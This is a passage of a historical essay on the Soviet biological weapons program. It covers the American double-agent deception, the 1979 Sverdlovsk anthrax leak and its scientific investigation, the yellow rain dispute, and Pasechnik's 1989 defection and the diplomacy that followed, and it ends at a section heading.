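The Soviet military's habit of matching the United States may have mattered more than strategy. Former Soviet officials repeatedly told the American researchers that their military had followed the American lead in technology and copied what it could. Danilevich said that the General Staff considered chemical weapons secondary, but matched everything the Americans had because the Soviet Union could not concede superiority to the United States. Generals who thought this way needed only to hear that the Americans were turning genetics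 into a weapon to want to do the same.

### Did Soviet officials believe Nixon?

The United States disposed of its biological weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972, four months after the Convention opened for signature, it let a four-member Soviet delegation into former germ warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, which the National Cancer Institute was taking over. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet minister of health, led the delegation and complained at a press conference afterward of the visit's "superficiality". Nicholas Wade, who reported on the visit for *Science*, wrote that the conversion had hardly begun and that the visitors saw the building much as the Army had left it. Wade wondered whether they suspected that offensive research was still going on.

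The visit came too late to affect the decision to expand the Soviet program, which the leadership had probably made the year before. It is also weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. If the minister knew his government was secretly building weapons, he had good reason to sound unconvinced by American openness.

The KGB's briefings on the supposed American program raise the same doubt. They show what the KGB wanted weapons scientists to think, whether or not its leaders believed it. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, saw enough raw reporting to know that the American program had ended. They may not have passed this on. The GRU was known for giving the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces, which the generals then used to get money from the Politburo.

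Soviet officials said the United States had closed its military sites and moved the work to universities and private companies, a theory that empty military laboratories could not disprove. It was false but not absurd. The Army told Congress in 1977 that its old biological program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms. A Soviet analyst who knew about those contracts could reasonably ask what had become of them.

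Wellerstein argues that the Soviet Union broke the treaty because its officials assumed the Americans were cheating, as they would have done themselves. Many probably did assume this, particularly those who saw only what the GRU gave them. But Leitenberg writes that between 1971 and 1992 Soviet intelligence never found the sites of the supposed secret work in the United States. The Soviet program kept growing for most of that time. If belief in an American program had been the main reason for it, 20 years of failing to find one should have led somebody to ask questions.

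### The American deception

Soviet officials had another reason to doubt Nixon, because part of the American government was contradicting him. From 1965 the FBI and the Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. Wellerstein, reporting a talk by Leitenberg, traces the biological part to a test near Johnston Island in the Pacific, which the Soviets had apparently observed. The Americans used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the test had involved a different germ and that the United States was continuing a vigorous biological program.

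Before November 1969 that last claim was more or less true. The FBI and the Army kept sending the same message after Nixon's announcement, when it meant falsely telling Moscow that the United States was keeping a covert offensive program despite publicly renouncing biological weapons.

The best known of the double agents was Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints an account of how the FBI used him as bait for a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. Cassidy fed his Soviet handlers false information for two decades, mainly to convince them that the United States had a large chemical weapons program and to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, describes how the Americans passed the false biological story through Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who was spying for them, and through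 other sources. Cassidy's handlers also worked for the GRU, so the false reports were reaching the agency that supplied the General Staff with its estimates of the American threat.

According to Leitenberg, nobody outside the operation was supervising it or knew it was sending these messages. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, when American diplomats were negotiating over biological weapons and nuclear missiles. Somebody saw the danger, and the messages had stopped by the middle of the year.

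The Army began destroying its germs at Pine Bluff in May 1971. At about that time, the Army and the FBI stopped telling the Soviets that the program was still running, but this did not undo the harm. Wellerstein asks how a government could withdraw such a story. If the Americans had told Moscow that the earlier reports were fabrications, Soviet officials would have had no reason to believe it, and they would have learned which of their sources to distrust. So the false reports stayed in Soviet files.

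The deception overlapped with the period when Ovchinnikov wrote his memorandum and the Soviet government made its decision. Garthoff suspected that this was more than coincidence. According to Ramsay's account, he told a conference at Princeton in 2001 that an FBI and Army double-agent operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents. The account adds that the operation may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to violate the Convention by making it think the United States was doing so. It is unclear whether this second claim came from Garthoff or from the person reporting his remarks.

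Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history. They suggested that it had reinforced a belief the Soviet side already held, and wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the program's work on anthrax. The Bangor Daily News quoted the passage about anthrax when the book came out.

Two years later Leitenberg argued the opposite much more definitely, telling Congress that the deception had been incomprehensibly foolish but had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior managers from the program. He also had the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. They never mention the American reports, but he acknowledged that the papers could not settle whether the reports had influenced Soviet policy.

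The two positions can both be true, since the false reports could have led Soviet officials to make more anthrax without causing them to break the treaty. But there is little evidence for either. No published Soviet document connects the reports to anthrax. Work on the largest anthrax plant, at Stepnogorsk, began more than ten years after the last message, and the accident at Sverdlovsk was a more immediate reason to build it. As for the opposing claim, people who served in the late 1980s would not necessarily have known which GRU report had impressed the General Staff in 1970. The lack of any mention of the reports in papers from that period also proves very little.

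A better argument for Leitenberg's conclusion is that the people who wanted the program had their own reasons. Ovchinnikov needed money regardless of what the FBI told the GRU, and Smirnov had been promoting biological weapons since the 1950s. When Zilinskas listed six factors behind the decision in 2016, he did not include the American deception. Yet he also wrote that Smirnov used intelligence about a secret American effort to try to persuade doubtful generals. A report from a trusted agent that the Americans were cheating would have been very useful to him. The deception probably helped Smirnov win an argument he would have made anyway.

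### Did American restraint encourage the cheating?

One argument is that the American renunciation and the treaty itself encouraged the Soviet Union to cheat. By 1972 the United States had destroyed its antipersonnel germs and could not answer a biological attack in kind, and the treaty had no inspections. A country that cheated could hope to become the only major power with biological weapons, and its enemies would not know that they needed to prepare. Zilinskas includes both surprise and the likelihood of keeping the secret among the reasons for the Soviet decision.

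No Soviet official is known to have argued for expanding the program because the Americans had given theirs up. In the surviving accounts, everyone who promoted the program cited an American threat instead. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov warned that the United States would use genetic engineering to make weapons, and the KGB told scientists that the Americans were already doing so. Officials who saw the renunciation as an opportunity would have been unlikely to promote the program by denying that the renunciation was real. They may have said something different in private, and the General Staff's records might show it. On present evidence, the treaty's lack of inspections did more to make cheating attractive than the American renunciation did.

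Many Soviet scientists and ordinary officers probably did not believe that the United States had ended its program, since they had no information to the contrary. Among the leaders, disbelief is harder to separate from indifference. They could have learned a good deal about whether the program had ended, but they seem not to have cared very much, since neither the public destruction of the American stocks nor the failure to find a hidden program led them to reconsider. Most likely, they ignored American restraint and used disbelief as a convenient reason to do so.

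The Soviet Union would probably have expanded its program even if the United States had kept its own. It had been working on biological weapons since 1928, when it was not responding to any particular country and Germany was not yet an enemy. The secret decree of August 1967 responded to an American program that still existed. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work from before 1969. A continuing American program would have given Soviet scientists more to copy, and Smirnov, who made false claims about an American threat, would have had a real one to cite.

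The history of chemical weapons counts against the idea that an American biological arsenal would have discouraged a Soviet one. The United States openly kept its chemical weapons after 1969 as a deterrent, but the Soviet Union still built up a large stockpile. Russia later declared 40,000 tons, and Zilinskas thinks the Soviet stockpile had been much larger. The comparison is rough, because chemical weapons were easier to use in battle and no treaty yet forbade owning them.

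American restraint might have made a difference in one way, by helping the Soviet officers who wanted to end the germ program. Some had already lost patience with it while the American program was still running. Nixon's decision gave them a new argument, that the richest military power in the world had tried these weapons and given them up. They would have had a hard time against Ovchinnikov's promises in any case, but the false American reports made it harder because Smirnov could reply that the Americans had not given up any of their weapons.

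One clear effect of the renunciation was to make the Soviet program illegal. If Nixon had kept the American arsenal, the two governments would very likely have stayed deadlocked over inspections, and there would have been no Convention in 1972. The Soviet government could then have built the same weapons without breaking the Geneva Protocol, and would have had much less reason to hide them in a civilian organization.

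## What happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979?

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The wind carried them across the southern part of the city, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the facility within a year, but independent scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992.

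Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Its bacteria can turn into tough spores that survive in soil for decades. People can catch it through a cut in the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The skin form usually heals, while the other two usually kill people who go untreated. Both governments agreed that the disease at Sverdlovsk was anthrax but disputed whether the victims had eaten the bacteria or inhaled them.

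### The accident and the cover story

The facility was in Compound 19, a military site with apartment houses for about 5,000 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an air vent. This account comes from people who had worked in the Soviet program. The Russian military denies that the facility caused the outbreak.

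The first patients reached hospital on April 4. The military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on April 11, nine days after the release. Patients who died spent only a day or two in hospital on average, so an earlier warning might have saved some of them. In *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (2002), Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who later investigated the outbreak, uses it as an example of how government secrecy delays diagnosis.

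Pyotr Burgasov, then deputy minister of health, led the response. In 2001 he would blame the Aralsk smallpox outbreak on a weapons test. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the measures taken. From April 12 most suspected cases went to a single city hospital. Workers buried the dead in one section of a cemetery, in coffins packed with chlorinated lime. Medical teams visited patients' homes, gave antibiotics to their families and disinfected their kitchens. Clinics offered vaccination to 59,000 healthy adults, and about 80 percent of them had at least one dose.

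Other measures fit the story about meat. Inspectors at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned uninspected meat coming from the south. In a leaflet dated April 18, the authorities told residents not to buy meat from private sellers, and they printed 20,000 copies. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most victims lived, and workers asphalted several dirt streets. Neither step would have protected anyone from bad meat, so somebody directing the response probably suspected that the germ had come through the air.

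The KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1980 a Soviet medical journal published a short article that attributed the outbreak to infected livestock and mentioned no deaths. A legal journal reported that two people had gone to prison or received other sentences for selling meat from sick animals.

### What American intelligence knew by 1980

The first American reports relied on rumor. In October 1979 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency each reported a Soviet emigrant's story of an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk that had killed 40 to 60 people. Both dated the accident to May and said the evidence was inconclusive. Early in 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt published an anonymous account of an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths from anthrax.

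Analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted communications from the previous spring. Wampler and Blanton describe how the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city, as had Boris Petrovsky, the health minister who had complained about his tour of Fort Detrick. Further details came secondhand from Soviet doctors.

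An interagency committee concluded in March 1980 that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons program at the facility. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* contains both this finding and the department's dissent. The department agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but did not think the evidence showed that the facility was still producing them.

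The committee was right about the airborne release, but some of the evidence behind the American case was wrong. No one has confirmed an explosion. The CIA argued that the Soviet government had relied almost exclusively on military forces to deal with the outbreak, but Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had played little part in the medical response. American analysts also could not see how people could keep falling ill for nearly two months after one release, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud.

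### Raising the matter with Moscow

On March 17, 1980, the American ambassador, Thomas Watson, asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry for an explanation, as the Convention's article on consultation allows. The press reported the accusation within a day. A State Department spokesman spoke of "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* cited the affair as an example of the Carter administration overreacting and sending mixed signals.

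The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals. A Foreign Ministry official also complained that everything the ambassador had said in private had become public, Watson reported to Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The State Department rejected the explanation but proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists.

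Those talks did not take place. Foreigners could not visit Sverdlovsk without permission. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the United States could not force an investigation. American officials also worried that Moscow might invite the World Health Organization to investigate on terms that kept foreign specialists out of the city.

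Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger in 1969, later noted that some people blamed the leaks for ruining any chance of a diplomatic settlement. The publicity did give Soviet officials a grievance, but they had been telling their own citizens about tainted meat since the previous April and had little apparent reason to tell the Americans anything else in private.

### Why scientists believed the meat story

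In 1980 the CIA asked Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was not convinced. He saw no sign of the intestinal cases that the American theory of a second wave required, which made him doubt the secondhand reports from Soviet doctors. Donald Ellis, an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979, had also noticed nothing unusual.

After years of requests, Meselson met four of the Soviet physicians in Moscow in August 1986. In April 1988 Burgasov and two colleagues presented their account to more than 200 scientists and officials in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that a plant near Sverdlovsk had failed to sterilize bone meal, which farmers fed to their animals. By their account, the animals caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat illegally. The physicians counted 96 human cases, 79 of them intestinal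 and 17 of the skin. They showed color autopsy photographs of bleeding lesions in the victims' intestines.

In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called this account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, where a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. In the city of Yaroslavl, 27 people had died in 1927 of what doctors diagnosed as intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage. Doctors could not easily tell the intestinal and inhaled forms apart by their symptoms.

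The length of the outbreak also seemed to support the infected-meat explanation. The usual estimate, based on very few human cases, was that inhaled anthrax caused illness within two to six days. At Sverdlovsk, new patients appeared for about six weeks, as they might if families were still eating infected meat from their refrigerators. The Americans had added meat to their own theory for the same reason.

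The United States government had also damaged its credibility in the early 1980s by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Scientists, including Meselson, helped show that the evidence did not support the accusation. Much of the evidence on Sverdlovsk was secret, so outsiders could not check whether it was any better. Some scientists pointed out that even a leak from the facility might have come from vaccine research, which the Convention allows.

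In a May 1988 report, the CIA described the new Soviet account as a continuing deception. It criticized, among other things, the claim that so many victims were men because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat.

Meselson was right to ask for autopsy evidence and a visit to the city, but he went further than his evidence allowed. He wrote that Soviet cooperation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. But all the important evidence had come from Soviet officials, whose government was under suspicion, and no independent scientist had seen the patients' records or spoken to their families.

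### The lymph nodes

In 1990 Russian journalists began publishing interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the story about meat. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said that military work had caused the epidemic, but gave no details. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in August 1993. The team included Guillemin and Olga Yampolskaya, a doctor who had treated the victims in 1979 and met Meselson in 1986.

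Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the autopsies and still had tissue and organs from 42 victims. In 1992 they reexamined the samples with Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarizes what they found.

Lymph nodes trap germs coming from nearby organs, so damaged nodes help show where an infection entered the body. The nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 victims, but those around the intestines had bled in only nine. This meant the victims had inhaled the germ.

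The intestines themselves had bleeding lesions in 39 of the 42. The bacteria had probably reached the intestines through the blood, so the Soviet physicians' photographs could have been genuine and still misleading. The pathologists had no good study of confirmed intestinal anthrax for comparison, so the tissue evidence alone left some room for doubt.

### One day and one source

The team needed to know where the victims had been when they inhaled the spores, because the lymph nodes could not show where the spores had come from.

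The hospital records were gone, so the team began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files in order to compensate the families. They compared the list with gravestones, autopsy notes and surviving hospital lists. Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, about where each person had worked and gone before falling ill.

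Most of the patients lived or worked in the south of the city. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Nine of these 66 lived and regularly worked outside that area, but relatives and friends said that five of the nine had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, April 2, as one family's diary confirmed, and the men went home each evening. If they inhaled the spores at the base, they must have done so in the daytime that week.

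The team then mapped where all 66 patients had probably been during the day, placing workers at their workplaces, the reservists at the base, and pensioners and people on vacation at home. Of the 66, 57 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern city limit. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and the team placed them at home instead, which raised the count to 60. This makes the pattern look a little neater than it was, but 57 out of 66 is still striking. Contaminated meat would have been unlikely to produce such a strip, because people who bought it from private sellers could have taken it home to any part of the city.

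Farther out, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, all along the same line. The most distant, Abramovo, was 50 kilometers from Compound 19. Local veterinarians reported the deaths or forced slaughter of seven sheep and a cow there, beginning on April 5. The villagers said no people had fallen ill. Meselson and colleagues suggest that sheep are more susceptible than humans.

Finally, the team obtained the city airport's weather records, which an American research center had archived. They looked for a time between the reservists' arrival on April 2 and the first illnesses on April 4 when the wind had blown from the north-northwest, along the line of victims. In that period, it blew from that direction only on April 2, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. Compound 19 was at the upwind end of the line.

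The argument is strong because its parts came from different sources, none of which had been trying to support a theory about Compound 19. Veterinarians had counted dead sheep, airport staff had recorded the wind, and families remembered where people had worked. The team could not explain why none of the inhalation cases was younger than 24, but the meat story had never convincingly explained this either.

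### How many people died?

Published counts differ mainly because writers use different lists:

- **64 deaths** is the figure the Soviet physicians gave in 1988, out of 96 cases.
- **68 deaths** is the number of names on the Russian government's compensation list. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) used it when the team published its findings.
- **66 deaths** is the team's own count. It removed three people from the compensation list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whose autopsy did. It also identified 11 survivors, for a total of 77 cases.
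- **About 100 deaths** appears in several later works. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* mentions witnesses who put the toll at around 105.

Early press reports of a thousand deaths were almost certainly wrong. The compensation list included 41 of the 42 people whose autopsies showed anthrax and 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead on surviving hospital lists. If the compensation list had missed hundreds of deaths, the autopsy and hospital records should contain many more names that are not on it. The true death toll could still be somewhat higher than 66, partly because the team did not interview anyone inside Compound 19.

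### The Russian objections

Some Russian officers and scientists still reject these findings. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Defense Ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, told a newspaper that nobody on the base had fallen ill. But the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

In *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, a Moscow newspaper article, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) argue in more detail that a release from Compound 19 could not have caused the outbreak. They point out that the wind had changed by April 3 and that northerly winds account for only about 2 percent of the airport's records for that April. People south of the compound nevertheless kept falling ill for weeks.

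The weather figures are correct, and Meselson's team had published much the same ones. But the wind mattered only when people breathed in the spores, which could be weeks before they fell ill. If spores had escaped throughout April, the changing winds would have scattered victims in several directions. The team instead found them in a narrow strip, as one day of steady wind would produce. That wind was rare later in the month, which is evidence for a release on April 2.

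This reply works only if inhaled anthrax can take weeks to develop. Petrov and colleagues say that it takes no more than six days. They accuse Meselson of borrowing a longer figure from an experiment at an American goat-hair mill, in which monkeys breathed in spores day after day. But Meselson's team based its figure of about six weeks on the time between April 2 and the last known cases in Sverdlovsk. The team also cited experiments in which spores survived in monkeys' lungs for many weeks and some animals fell ill only after about 90 days. Most people in Sverdlovsk fell ill much sooner, commonly after nine or ten days. Even a death on June 12, the date Petrov and colleagues give for the last victim, would fall within the range seen in monkeys.

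They also say that animals died in late March, before the supposed release. The team found a document about a sheep slaughtered on March 28, but no proof that it had anthrax. The earliest confirmed animal cases date from April 5. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and one earlier case would not explain the cases in a line of villages downwind of Compound 19.

Another objection is that more people fell ill some way south of the compound than right beside it. But a cloud widens as it drifts, so it can pass over more people, and nobody knows exactly where the residents of the two compounds were that day.

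Petrov and colleagues propose instead that saboteurs moved spraying machines around southern Sverdlovsk at night. They largely abandon the Soviet position, since they accept that victims inhaled the germ. They give no good reason why the victims' locations would line up with the wind direction on April 2, or why saboteurs would have infected sheep 50 kilometers away.

### What the preserved tissue showed

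The Russian critics also relied on genetics. In 1998 American and Russian scientists reported that tissue from 11 victims seemed to contain several strains of anthrax. Yevstigneyev said that a single bomb would not have held four strains, and Petrov and colleagues wrote that the strains came from North America and South Africa. Even if several strains had been present, they would have been weak evidence against a leak, because a weapons laboratory might well keep more than one. Several strains would have been harder to reconcile with a single contaminated batch of bone meal.

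Later studies weakened the claim. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, found signs of a single dominant strain. One victim's sample had the genetic markers of a group that occurs mainly in Europe and parts of Asia. An earlier test had linked the strain to a western North American group because the two groups share an ancestor. The victim's sample also had a rare mutation, as did every other sample that gave a clear result.

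Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of the anthrax bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims. They concluded that it was consistent with a natural Russian strain, and found no trace of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance. They saw no mixture of strains in either sample, but earlier tests had not found one in those two victims either, so the result does not fully explain the signs of mixed strains in some of the other tissue.

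### What the leak proved

The pathology and the map together prove that people inhaled anthrax that had escaped from a military site, but not what the site was doing with it. A natural strain could have come from a vaccine laboratory as easily as from a weapons plant. Meselson and colleagues wrote in 1994 that the nature of the work there remained to be learned, so the Los Angeles Times reported only a possible breach of the Convention.

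The size of the release might have settled the question, because a large one would be hard to explain as vaccine research. Meselson's team thought it could have been quite small. American intelligence analysts thought it was far larger, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American program, said that he and other experts had "hooted" at Meselson's estimate. The map could not show which estimate was right, since any estimate depended on assumptions about how easily inhaled anthrax infects people.

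The evidence that Compound 19 was producing weapons comes mainly from insiders. Alibek said it made anthrax on an industrial scale. Yevstigneyev maintained that in 1979 it held only a few ampoules of the bacteria for testing vaccines. But he also said a workshop there had earlier built copies of American germ bombs, which the military tested on its Aral Sea island to study the clouds they formed. He called this work defensive, much as the American government later described the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomb.

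Alibek's account is more convincing, since Yevstigneyev was also wrong about whether anyone on the base had died. Even proof of a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, however, would have shown only that the Soviet military was breaking the treaty at one site. Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defense, so the accident there revealed nothing about Biopreparat or the weapons work in its civilian institutes. American officials alleged a much larger program during the 1980s, but Wampler and Blanton note that they still underestimated it.

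## How was the program exposed, and did it end?

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, exposed the program when he defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American agencies had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, but they had badly underestimated the effort. Russia admitted to the program in 1992 and promised to end it. Most of the civilian side did end, as Westerners who later paid for peaceful research at the old institutes could see. No outsiders have been able to check the three main military institutes, and the American government says Russia still has an offensive program.

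### What Western agencies knew before 1989

Some of the first detailed Western information about the Soviet program came from the German army, which captured several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers soon after it invaded in 1941. Some of the prisoners had worked at military sites in peacetime. Two German intelligence officers, Walter Hirsch and Heinrich Kliewe, collected what these prisoners knew about chemical and germ warfare. American forces captured both officers in 1945, and they willingly shared their findings. Kliewe had counted three institutes around Moscow and four around Leningrad that were doing offensive work when the war began. Zilinskas considers some of this information wrong but much of it worthwhile.

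In 1969, American analysts could not say which germs the Soviet Union had. Ten years later, the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk drew their attention to one military site. David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who inspected sites in Russia and Iraq, writes in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had "an impressive catalogue" of intelligence pointing to an offensive program.

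The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention almost six years before Pasechnik defected. The State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) traces the first formal finding against the Soviet Union under the Convention to a report to Congress in January 1984. The accusation was correct, but the United States did not know how large the program was and could not prove its case to doubters.

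The program's size was hard to judge from satellite images because, as Smithson points out, germ laboratories have few distinctive features on the outside. Until 1989, no senior member of the program had reached the West.

Western opinion about the weapons probably mattered too. Officials who still held the American view of 1969 that germs had little military use would have found it hard to imagine the Soviet Union employing tens of thousands of people to develop them. Kelly says it took a defector to get senior policymakers' attention, although intelligence had been accumulating for years.

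### Yellow rain

The "yellow rain" charge damaged the Reagan administration's credibility over Sverdlovsk. It began in September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that sickened people and killed some. American officials blamed the communist governments of Laos and Vietnam and said the Soviet Union was supplying the poison.

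Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which a laboratory had found trichothecenes, toxins that certain molds produce. Government chemists in the United States and Britain then tested many more samples and could not find the toxins. The yellow spots that refugees had brought out were full of pollen. Matthew Meselson and several colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large groups to defecate. In Thailand in 1984, the scientists got caught in a shower of bee droppings.

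Bees do not explain why people fell ill, but disease was common among people fleeing through the jungle. When American officials questioned refugees again, more carefully, many of the accounts turned out to be secondhand or inconsistent. A few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. The evidence for a Soviet toxin weapon is very weak, although the American government has never withdrawn the charge.

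In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union, in a single finding, of keeping a secret biological weapons program and of involvement in the "yellow rain" toxin attacks alleged in Southeast Asia. Scientists who had investigated yellow rain had good reason to distrust the charge about the secret program as well. Matthew Meselson correctly argued that yellow rain was bee feces, but he also found it plausible that tainted meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, as the Soviets claimed, when the actual cause was a leak from a military facility.

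### Pasechnik's information

Pasechnik, who ran the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to the British in late October 1989 while in France on business. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), a collection of translated Kremlin papers, he told them that Biopreparat was an enormous weapons organization under civilian cover, and that its scientists were using genetic engineering to develop new germs. The British quietly passed this on to the Americans.

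He was a much better source than the emigrants and intercepted messages of the previous decade. He had managed one of the institutes and had recent, detailed knowledge of several others, so the British could ask him about particular buildings and the people in them. Like Biopreparat's other managers, he knew much less about the army's side of the program.

### The argument in Moscow

Soviet officials realized that Pasechnik could give away many of their secrets, and they began to prepare for questions. The papers that Hoffman published come from Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the party's Central Committee. The first, a note of December 19, 1989, about Sverdlovsk, records a high-level decision to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes, while hinting that the military site might have been involved.

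On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a slightly more open draft resolution. The ministry wanted to tell Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation, and to offer the United States some information about biological matters. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later, writing that there had been no accident at the military site. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans, because it would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons.

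Yazov was lying about the accident, or repeating a lie, but he was right that one admission would lead to others. The Foreign Ministry gave in the next day, and Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, removed its proposal, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording." Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov had no right to disclose information about biological weapons to the people on his mailing list.

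The British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest on May 14, 1990, saying they had information about a large secret program. That date is almost certainly right, although Leitenberg puts the protest in mid-March. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, took detailed notes of the ambassadors' visit in May, and the Kremlin reacted the next day.

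In response, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, at Gorbachev's request. He gave Gorbachev a very selective history of the program, which Hoffman takes as evidence that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to foreigners.

Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew before this letter. Hoffman finds his earlier role unclear, while Leitenberg and Smithson think he had known for years. The question matters less after May 15, because even a misleading letter gave him enough information to know that a flat denial was false. According to Leitenberg, he continued to deny the program to President George H. W. Bush, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, and US Secretary of State James Baker.

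Baker raised the matter with Shevardnadze that week, in a limousine on the way to a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that was also home to the Soviet army's main institute for virus weapons. Baker gave him a short paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze said that "he didn't think it could be so" but that he would look into it.

In late July a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer. Shevardnadze delivered it to Baker on August 1, saying, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story that might have given Baker doubts about his honesty, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

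### Why London and Washington kept it private

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. They almost always did so in private, and the program continued.

The timing explains much of the Western governments' caution. The Berlin Wall fell about two weeks after Pasechnik defected. When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta that December, he did not mention biological weapons. The Western governments wanted a united Germany inside NATO and needed Soviet consent, because the Soviet Union had occupation rights dating from 1945 and hundreds of thousands of troops in East Germany. Negotiators were also finishing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, and the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, signed in July 1991.

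A public scandal over the biological weapons program would have endangered these agreements, and START also needed Senate approval. Senators who already distrusted the Soviet Union could reasonably have asked why the United States should sign another treaty with a government that was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

Bush and Thatcher also had to consider Gorbachev's position. He was dealing with food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and Georgia, and a challenge from Yeltsin. By the winter of 1990 he was relying on hard-liners, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Forcing him to confront the army over its most secret program might have brought him down sooner, and his successor could have been much worse.

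In 1990 it was defensible to press Moscow privately. When the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk in 1980, Moscow denied the accusation within days. Private pressure got foreign experts into four Biopreparat institutes within eight months of the ambassadors' protest. But Gorbachev faced no visible consequences for refusing to close the program, and neither did the officials who were advising him to lie. The argument for silence also weakened after Germany united in October 1990, although the START treaty was still unsigned.

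### The visits of 1991

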